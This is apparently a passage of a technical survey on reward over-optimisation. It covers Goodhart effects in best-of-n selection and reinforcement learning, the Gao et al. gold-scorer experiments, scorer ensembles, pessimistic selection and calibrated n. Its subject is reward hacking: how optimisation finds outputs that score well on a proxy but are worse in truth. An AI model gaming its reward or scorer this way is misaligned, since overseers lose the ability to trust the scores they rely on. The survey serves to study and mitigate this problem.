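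The Bayesian remedy is to shrink each score. In the example with 96 images, the user multiplies the winning score by b and expects a quality of 1.8. This corrects the expectation, but the same image still wins because every score shrinks by the same factor. The choice can change only if some scores are known to be less reliable than others. With Var(X) = 1, an image that scores 3.0 with error variance 1 has expected quality 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with error variance 0.25 has expected quality 2.0. HPSv3 outputs a spread for each image, but it learned that spread from disagreement among annotators, so the spread may be small even for images unlike its training data.

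This model predicts a shortfall and never a decline. Going from 96 images to 10,000 raises the average winning score from 3.5 to 5.4 and true quality from 1.8 to 2.7. True quality need not be normal for this to hold. Compare two quality levels, x and a higher one x′. By Bayes' rule, seeing a score s multiplies the odds of x′ against x by

f(s − x′) / f(s − x),

where f is the probability density of the error. If log f is concave, as it is for normal errors, this ratio never falls as s rises. A higher score is then never bad news, whatever the distribution of quality.

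Exponentially distributed error in the score is the borderline case, since its log density is a straight line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse this case for quality uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Beyond a certain score, further selection does not change average quality. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, and they call it strong when further selection is harmful.

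### Heavy-tailed error

An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds z falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tz) · P(Z > z) grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are the standard example. With light-tailed error, an extreme score usually requires both a good image and an error that raises its score. With heavy tails, the more likely cause is a single very large error, which may occur as easily on a bad image as on a good one.

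Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved two results for the case where quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of images above a score threshold returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated that, for a power-law error, average quality rises at first, then drops steeply back to its starting value.

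Heavy-tailed error can therefore make the average quality of selected images peak and then decline. But independent error, whatever its distribution, cannot make selected images worse on average than unselected ones, because a better image is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one with the same error.

Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty that developers use to restrain training. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A generator that produces errors above 1,000 once in every thousand images gains about 1.5 points of average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. If it produces errors above a million once in every million images, it gains the same 1.5 points with a divergence of 0.00003 nats. If the error were normal with variance 1, shifting its average by 1.5 would require a divergence of at least 1.1 nats.

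Current scorers probably don't have such tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language, and the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 generated texts were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high scores, and found that using the best one in 1% of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.026 points. Among image scorers, CLIPScore and ratings from 1 to 5 have a maximum, so error can't raise an image's score without limit. For PickScore, the evidence against heavy tails is that viewers clearly preferred its choice from 100 images, which keeps only the top 1%. If errors followed a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Even with ρ = 0.99, that would mean keeping at least the top 14%, and the correlation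 of 0.71 in the example above would rule out selection.

### Errors that depend on the image

If independent, light-tailed errors cannot cause a decline, the declines that researchers have measured with language models must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent. In their example, quality is standard normal, and the error has standard deviation 2 for images with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come from the middling images. The paper says that average quality tends to 0 as the score rises. This looks like a slip, because selection still favours the best of the middling images, so the limit is 1. With either limit, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

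Moving the noisy range to between −2 and −1 lowers the limit to −1, which is below the unselected average, even though every error comes from a bell curve centred on zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version, in which average quality falls without bound. The error in their version has mean zero and the same variance at every quality level, but a thicker tail for worse options.

Rare flaws may be the more realistic danger for images. Return to the model with unit variances, and suppose that one image in a thousand contains a pattern that the scorer mistakes for excellence. Such an image has quality −3 and always scores 6. The averages for the winner of best-of-n are then:

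| n | Score | True quality | True quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 1.37 | 1.59 |
| 96 | 3.8 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | −1.01 | 2.29 |

Quality peaks at about n = 60 and has collapsed by n = 1,000, while the score rises throughout. An ordinary test set would barely reveal the problem, because the correlation between score and quality falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, and the scorer's accuracy on random pairs only from 75.0% to 74.9%. A scorer's published agreement with human choices is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under heavy selection.

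The independence assumption is clearly false for image scorers. The LAION predictor gives higher scores to realistic views, and the scorers that Hong and colleagues tested often gave higher scores to images with visible defects. Whether such errors cause a decline depends on how often the generator produces the overrated images and how bad those images are.

### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once someone optimises it.

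In **regressional** Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. This is the independent-error model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes the regressional type as the easiest to deal with because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it.

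**Extremal.** Optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Among ordinary pictures, a larger JPEG file often means more detail, but the generator that Black and colleagues trained to produce large files ended up making pure noise. A learned scorer can fail in this way wherever it had no training data. Best-of-n offers some protection because it can only choose among images that the generator already makes. Following a gradient or retraining the generator can lead to images that the original generator would almost never have made.

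In the **causal** type, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of long answers, which may be better on average because they are more informative. A scorer that learns to reward length will then select answers that are longer but no better. The "sixx ttutttas" caption described earlier fits this type, because pictures labelled "six turtles" usually show six turtles, but adding the label to a picture doesn't change how many turtles it shows.

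In the **adversarial** case, someone with different aims manipulates the measure. For example, a seller might alter product photos to pass a marketplace's quality filter. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their experiments because their models were too weak to form such strategies. A noise search can find the same flaws an attacker would look for, but it finds them by chance because it has no aims.

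### The divergence of best-of-n

Comparing levels of pressure requires a common scale, and for best-of-n the KL divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the generator's images that score below a given image. If ties never happen, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random image, and the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore makes an image n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and the divergence is

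K = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 96 this gives 3.57 nats. Going to 1,000 images adds only 2.3 nats, so the scale compresses large searches.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score. Different images can share a score, but the calculation above requires only that ties have probability zero, because the factor n·u^(n−1) depends only on an image's score.

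*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a fair coin where heads scores 1 and tails 0. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns heads almost every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The paper also proves that if no single output has a probability above δ, and all outputs have different scores, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ.

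Images made from thousands of random numbers practically never repeat, so the formula is accurate for a scorer that returns many decimals, but it fails for coarse ratings. If 10% of a generator's images get a 5 out of 5, best-of-96 amounts to picking a random image from those rated 5. The divergence is then ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and generating more images doesn't increase it.

The formula applies only to best-of-n. In a zero-order or trust-region search, later candidates depend on earlier scores, so 96 queries may move the distribution further than the formula's 3.57 nats.

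### A ceiling on the true gain

The divergence limits how much true quality can improve, whatever the scorer and the search method. Let Q be the original distribution of images, P the distribution after optimisation and K the divergence of P from Q. For any function f of an image, Jensen's inequality gives

ln E_Q[e^f] ≥ E_P[f − ln(P/Q)] = E_P[f] − K.

Set f = t(X − μ), where μ is the original average quality and t is any positive number. If quality is normal under Q with standard deviation σ, the left side equals t²σ²/2. Rearranging gives

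E_P[X] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

true gain ≤ σ√(2K).

Mroueh proves the same limit for any quality distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and points out that no algorithm can exceed it. At a divergence of 3.57 nats, the limit is 2.67σ. Best-of-96 with a perfect scorer reaches 2.49σ, which leaves little room for improvement.

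Replacing f by −f shows that quality also cannot fall by more than σ√(2K). A small divergence therefore limits the damage, provided that true quality has light tails. This is compatible with the heavy-tail result, in which a heavy-tailed error lets the score rise sharply at almost no divergence while true quality hardly changes.

### How far comparisons can carry

The ceiling ignores how much the scorer knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that depends on M, the number of human comparisons used to train it. In their model, every possible output has an independent normal quality with standard deviation σ. Each output is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The people who collect the comparisons choose the pairs without knowing the qualities or the future prompt, and the original generator's choices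 carry no information about quality either. Then

true gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit was proved above. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other output, so the best achievable result is roughly the maximum of 2pM normal draws.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choices of comparisons, starting generator and scorer achieve a gain of the same order, √min(log M, K), once p√(2M) is at least 4. Their construction takes about √(2M) outputs and compares every pair. If the comparisons contain random mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model, only the constant changes. In large cases, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2.

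At 3.57 nats, the second limit matters only if the data include fewer than about 35 images that suit the prompt. In that case, collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by 28%. The paper's experiments with language models agree well with this slow growth.

The independence assumption, under which a comparison between two images gives no information about a third, fits image scorers badly. Every candidate in a noise search is new, so the theorem would allow no gain, which PickScore's results contradict. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts, and no one can read its value directly from a real dataset. The result is more useful as evidence that returns to data diminish than as a way to calculate a safe budget.

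The theorem also does not explain over-optimisation. The scorer in the construction gives each output its expected quality given the data, so its average score is an unbiased forecast of true quality and maximising it does no harm. The paper recommends setting K at around log(pM) because a larger divergence risks over-optimisation, but that risk comes from scorers less well calibrated than the one in the proof.

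### When best-of-n fails, and a pessimistic repair

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop the independence assumption. They assume only that the scorer's mean squared error over the generator's own outputs for a prompt is ε², and that quality and scores lie between 0 and R. They measure best-of-n against a better distribution of outputs that the user would like to match. Its coverage, C, is the average over its outputs of how many times likelier it makes them than the generator does. Choosing at random from the generator's top 1%, for example, has C = 100. Up to a constant, best-of-n falls short of the better distribution by at most

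R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + √n·ε.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good image, and the second grows because selection concentrates error. Best-of-n makes each image at most n times as likely as in a single draw, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average size of the error among winners is at most √n·ε. For n = 96 and continuous scores, the exact factor is 6.9 rather than √96 = 9.8. A scorer with a typical error of 0.1 on random images could therefore have an average error of 0.69 on the winners.

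This is a worst case. With independent normal errors, quality keeps rising however large n gets. But Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow like √n·ε, by placing large errors on rare outputs, like the one-in-a-thousand flaw above. Even with the ideal n, the loss of best-of-n can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.01, that is 0.046 against 0.01, ignoring constants. Best-of-n does nearly as well as any method when the better distribution makes no output much more likely than the generator does, provided the user chooses n well.

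Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly the score can favour any one output. For a setting β > 0 it works as follows:

1. Generate and score n images.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights w = max{(score − λ)/β, 0} average 1.
3. Generate new images one at a time, and accept each with probability w·β/(R − λ).
4. Return the first accepted image, or one last fresh image if n attempts fail.

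Suppose four equally common images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and β is 0.2. The cutoff is then 0.5, and the pessimistic method returns the images with probabilities of 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0%. Best-of-n with a large n would almost always return the first image, as would the pessimistic method with β = 0.025.

The weights cannot exceed roughly R/β, however many images the user generates, so a rare overrated image stays rare. With the ideal β of ε/√C, the loss is of order √C·ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better order. Increasing n further doesn't weaken the guarantee, but if quality was above the guaranteed level by luck, it may still fall to that level. In their tests on maths problems, accuracy levelled off where best-of-n's accuracy declined.

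The method needs only images and scores, so it works with a black-box scorer. Choosing β is difficult because a user rarely knows ε for a particular prompt, and a scorer's accuracy on a public test set may be a poor guide to its accuracy on one generator's images. The method also assumes a known maximum score, such as 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a scorer with an open-ended scale needs a cap.

### Unhackable scores

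Instead of repairing the search, a developer might want a scorer that cannot mislead it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the generator may use any mixture of outputs, this condition holds only when the two rewards rank all mixtures in the same order or when one of the rewards is constant.

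A scorer that ranks every image correctly can still fail when a generator is trained on average score. Suppose images A, B and C have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0, and scores of 3, 1 and 0. A generator that always makes B has an average quality of 2 and an average score of 1. One that makes A half the time and C half the time has a higher average score, 1.5, but a lower average quality, also 1.5. This happens because averages depend on the gaps between scores, and here the gaps are wrong even though the order is right. A user who picks one image from a fixed set avoids this problem, because only the order matters. Skalse and colleagues find that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the generator can choose from only a finite set of behaviours.

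Nearly every learned scorer is hackable in this sense, so the definition does not help distinguish good scorers from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker test for scores that correlate with true quality on the original generator's outputs. Under this test, reward hacking occurs only if fully optimising the score leaves true quality below its original level. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

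The weaker test can miss failures that matter in practice, because it covers only the end point of optimisation. The scorer with the one-in-a-thousand flaw would pass, because with a million candidates some ordinary images score above 6 and the winner's quality recovers to about 3.4. But a user who stopped at 1,000 candidates would get an image worse than an unselected one.

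## Experiments that replace the human judge with a larger model

Collecting human judgements at many levels of optimisation pressure is expensive, so researchers who study language models often use a large model in place of the human judge. The usual design has four steps:

1. A generator writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and a large reward model, the gold scorer, labels the better answer in each pair.
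2. Smaller scorers, called proxies, learn from these labels in the way that ordinary scorers learn from human choices.
3. A search or a training run optimises the answers against one proxy.
4. The gold scorer grades the optimised answers.

Within the experiment, the gold score is correct by definition, so any gap between it and the proxy score comes from the proxy's errors. Researchers can measure that gap on as many answers as they can generate.

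The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold scorer had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They used the gold scorer to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, so the labels lacked the inconsistency of human choices. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing.

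Gao and colleagues optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter generator using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates answers, scores them and adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For best-of-n, a single pool of N answers is enough to estimate the expected gold score for every n up to N. If the answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, answer i has the highest proxy score in a random draw of n of them with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The expected gold score of the selected answer is the average of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

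### The fitted curves

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let K be the KL divergence from the original generator and d = √K. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the original generator, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy learned from.

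To find the peak, set the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gain is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gain is βd. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, which means four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times the distance of its peak, or 7.4 times the divergence. Its formula can't hold close to the start, where the slope would be infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

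Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). The gold scores still followed the curve in a later experiment that went up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They could not find a good formula for the proxy score, which rises roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough to predict reliably. A user who sees only the proxy score therefore has no obvious way to tell when the gold score has peaked.

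### A worked example

Suppose, using invented coefficients, that α = 1.0 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
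| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Generating 100 candidates gives 94% of the maximum gain, and generating 60,000 still gives 93%. The whole gain would disappear only at 25 nats, which takes about 200 billion candidates. With coefficients like these, generating too many candidates mostly wastes computation.

For reinforcement learning, with the invented values α = 0.75 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 1.34 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, a divergence of 20 nats, and disappears at 148 nats. Training can reach such divergences much more easily than best-of-n can, because each step builds on the one before.

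### Scorer size, data size and generator size

Larger proxies led to higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, while β fell as proxy size increased. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

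More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than extra passes over the same data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that over-optimisation did not begin sooner with the larger one. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger generator gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

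### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a generator, such as using a particular phrase more often, can add divergence without affecting either score. The same divergence, measured in nats, therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score.

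When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training, the gold score depended only on the divergence a run reached, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early. At equal divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

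They also used their curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh labels during optimisation. If a run covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and unchanged coefficients, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k. With the invented coefficients above, four stages would add 1.9 standard deviations at the old peak. They did not test this calculation, and it can't hold for large k because the formula implies unlimited gains from ever shorter stages.

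### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of data size. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for one with larger models. Their gold scorer, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

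As their theory predicted, this peak grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6-billion proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes. The same fit explained 80.3% with √M and 57.1% with M. The growth is slow, and going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds 89% as much to the peak as going from 3,000 to 30,000.

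A plain logarithm, under which the two increases would be equal, explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root. With exact labels, statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies but found no difference for the smallest.

Aouad and colleagues also trained proxies on noisy labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the choices. With these labels, the square-root curve explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. The paper's abstract gives 97% to 99%, which matches only the runs with exact labels. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. Results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights each answer by the exponential of a multiple of its proxy score. Tilting imitates the ideal result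 of training with a KL penalty, but they did not train a generator.

Some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts or longer training rather than from the larger number of comparisons. Every prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each proxy made one pass through its data in batches of 600, which gave one weight update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. The recorded peaks are also a best case, because finding the right n required the gold scorer.

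### Scorer ensembles

If separately trained scorers make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one scorer should get lower scores from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with open models. The gold scorer had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

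They combined the five scores r_1, …, r_5 in three ways:

- mean: the average of the scores
- worst case: the lowest score
- uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance

Suppose answer A gets 1 from all five proxies, while answer B gets 5 from one and 0.5 from each of the others. B ranks higher by mean score, with 1.4 against A's 1. But B's lowest score is 0.5, and its uncertainty-weighted score with λ = 0.5 is −0.22. A scores 1 on both measures, so it ranks higher under the other two rules.

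With 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score of best-of-n. The gain over the average single proxy was about 30% with exact labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Only the mean still showed a decline, and only with noisy labels. The improvement on a typical prompt was smaller than these percentages suggest. With noisy labels, the ensembles' choices beat those of single proxies on about 58% of prompts. The three rules barely differed, so most of the benefit at that point came from using five proxies rather than from the choice of rule. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the ensembles won 72% to 74% of the time.

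In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced the decline, but removing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single proxy, removing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained their scorers on human data and used a larger model only as the grader. They mainly asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, then trained five scorers from each. The 25 scorers had almost the same accuracy on test data, but two scorers from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies.

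The scores in an ensemble also have to be on a common scale. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, two scorers can agree on every comparison and still give very different numbers, which makes their minimum or median meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two responses' scores in each pair close to zero.

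On a summarisation task, best-of-n with a single scorer of the largest size beat the original generator 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five pretraining runs raised it to 90%. But the ensembles did not prevent changes in the outputs that every member mistakenly scored highly. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness still raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. When the score measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

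*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less compute, in which one network has three output layers. In reinforcement learning with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold scorer, it did about as well as three separate networks. But the three outputs depend on nearly all the same weights, so they may share even more errors than separate scorers with common pretraining do.

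### Choosing n or the temperature by calibration

Another remedy keeps the flawed proxy and limits how strongly the search relies on it. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. Let r(u) be the average true score of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. The expected true score of best-of-n is then ∫₀¹ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, and setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

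∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation for n. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks answer i from n candidates at random with probability

e^(λs_i) / Σ e^(λs_j),

where s_i is its proxy score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

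Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on answers from Coste's experiments, with 44-million-parameter proxies and 12,600 answers per prompt. Where the gold score under best-of-n peaked and then declined, soft best-of-n with a calibrated λ held it at the peak. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. In an artificial test, they made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of answers with the highest proxy scores. With about 50 or more candidates, the true score was about 10% higher under calibrated selection than under best-of-n.

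The method relies on a theorem that the true score has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is too general as stated, because the one-in-a-thousand flaw described earlier produces two turning points, and a solver could settle on the wrong one. The need for true scores is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. Getting them for images means collecting human judgements for the particular generator and scorer, including enough of the highest-scoring images to detect a problem among them.

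Soft selection helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that choose actions from images and instructions. With 75 candidates, no single temperature was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding constraint violations.

### How often best-of-n declines

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends of Gao's study with open models. Without label noise, however, they had difficulty seeing a decline in best-of-n, even with 12,500 candidates, so they used noisy labels in their plots of the effects of scorer size and data size.

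Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Whether or Where?* that declines were rare with existing scorers. They used tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming, so they did not need a gold scorer. They tested 13 scorers on five tasks, with up to 32 candidates per prompt. The highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations, and all six involved writing code.

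With one scorer, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on the coding task peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others, including Nemotron-340B, made the results worse from the start, so even a very large scorer can fail on a particular task. In a separate test of four scorers on maths problems, with up to 256 candidates, Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported decline when the scorers received both question and answer in the normal format.

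In contrast, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems that Gui and colleagues also used. The two papers tested different set-ups, and the result evidently depends on more than the task.

Gui and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, using half of the data to detect a problem and choose a maximum n, and the other half to measure the effect. In the six bad combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 candidates, about the same gain as soft best-of-n. A rising curve up to 32 candidates does not show that 1,000 would be safe, because a rare flaw may not appear in a small pool.

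### Test accuracy as a warning sign

A proxy's test loss does not always predict how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data. However, Coste and colleagues found a counterexample among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest test loss showed no over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

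Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a more systematic reversal. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories, either giving a verdict at once or reasoning in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter gold scorer supplied the labels and graded the results. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold scorer more often at every size tested, but story generators trained with the proxies that answered at once were better in seven of eight matched comparisons.

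The experiments measured quality in Elo points, a rating based on wins and losses. With proxies and generators of 4 billion parameters, training with the reasoning proxy raised the gold rating to 803 before it fell to 501. With the other proxy, the gold rating peaked at 961. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of proxy were also trained by different methods.

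In the data of Gui and colleagues, however, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as a measure designed for the purpose. This may be because their candidates all came from unchanged generators, so the test answers resembled those the scorer had to choose among. In Raychev's experiments, training moved the generator away from the human-written stories in the accuracy test. If this explanation is right, test accuracy on a generator's own outputs is more informative for best-of-n than for training.

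### Errors the gold scorer shares

The gold scorer is a learned model, so it can be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimisation can come from a gap between the proxy and the labels, or from a gap between the labels and what people want. Their design measures only the first gap. If the proxy and gold scorer share a flaw, optimisation can raise both scores while people find the answers getting worse. The gold scorer may also score heavily optimised answers wrongly because they can be unlike anything in its training data. The measured peak in gold score may therefore come earlier or later than the point at which people would rate the answers highest.

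Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence that a larger scorer shares errors with proxies trained on the same human data. They graded the same generators with a larger T5 scorer trained on that data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen it. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's grades revealed more reward hacking than the T5 scorer's. The larger T5 scorer agreed with human choices on only 79.5% of test pairs for summaries and 71.5% for assistant replies.

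Shared errors might also explain part of Raychev's result. The gold scorer gave verdicts without reasoning and was trained by the same method as the best-performing proxies, so those proxies may have produced generators that suited this particular scorer. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the test with a different judge, but the result was inconclusive.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows how a gold score can mislead. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes that let water through and damage vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

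## Experiments that search a generator's input noise

In the image experiments, researchers keep a trained generator's weights fixed and search its input noise for images that one scorer rates highly. They then grade the selected images with held-out scorers. This is a looser test of over-optimisation than the gold-scorer experiments with language models, since two image scorers may disagree only because they measure different things, as the LAION predictor and CLIPScore do.

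### Lost variety on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues used a generator that makes a picture of any requested ImageNet class, such as "volcano" or "Siberian husky". For each picture, they tried up to 256 noise vectors and kept the image that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. They repeated this until they had 50,000 pictures, then graded the whole set.

The Inception Score, which rises when another classifier recognises the pictures confidently, kept improving as the number of candidates grew, but FID, which measures how far the set's image features are from those of real photographs, eventually got worse. This happened because precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, rose while recall, roughly the share of real variety that the generated set covers, fell.

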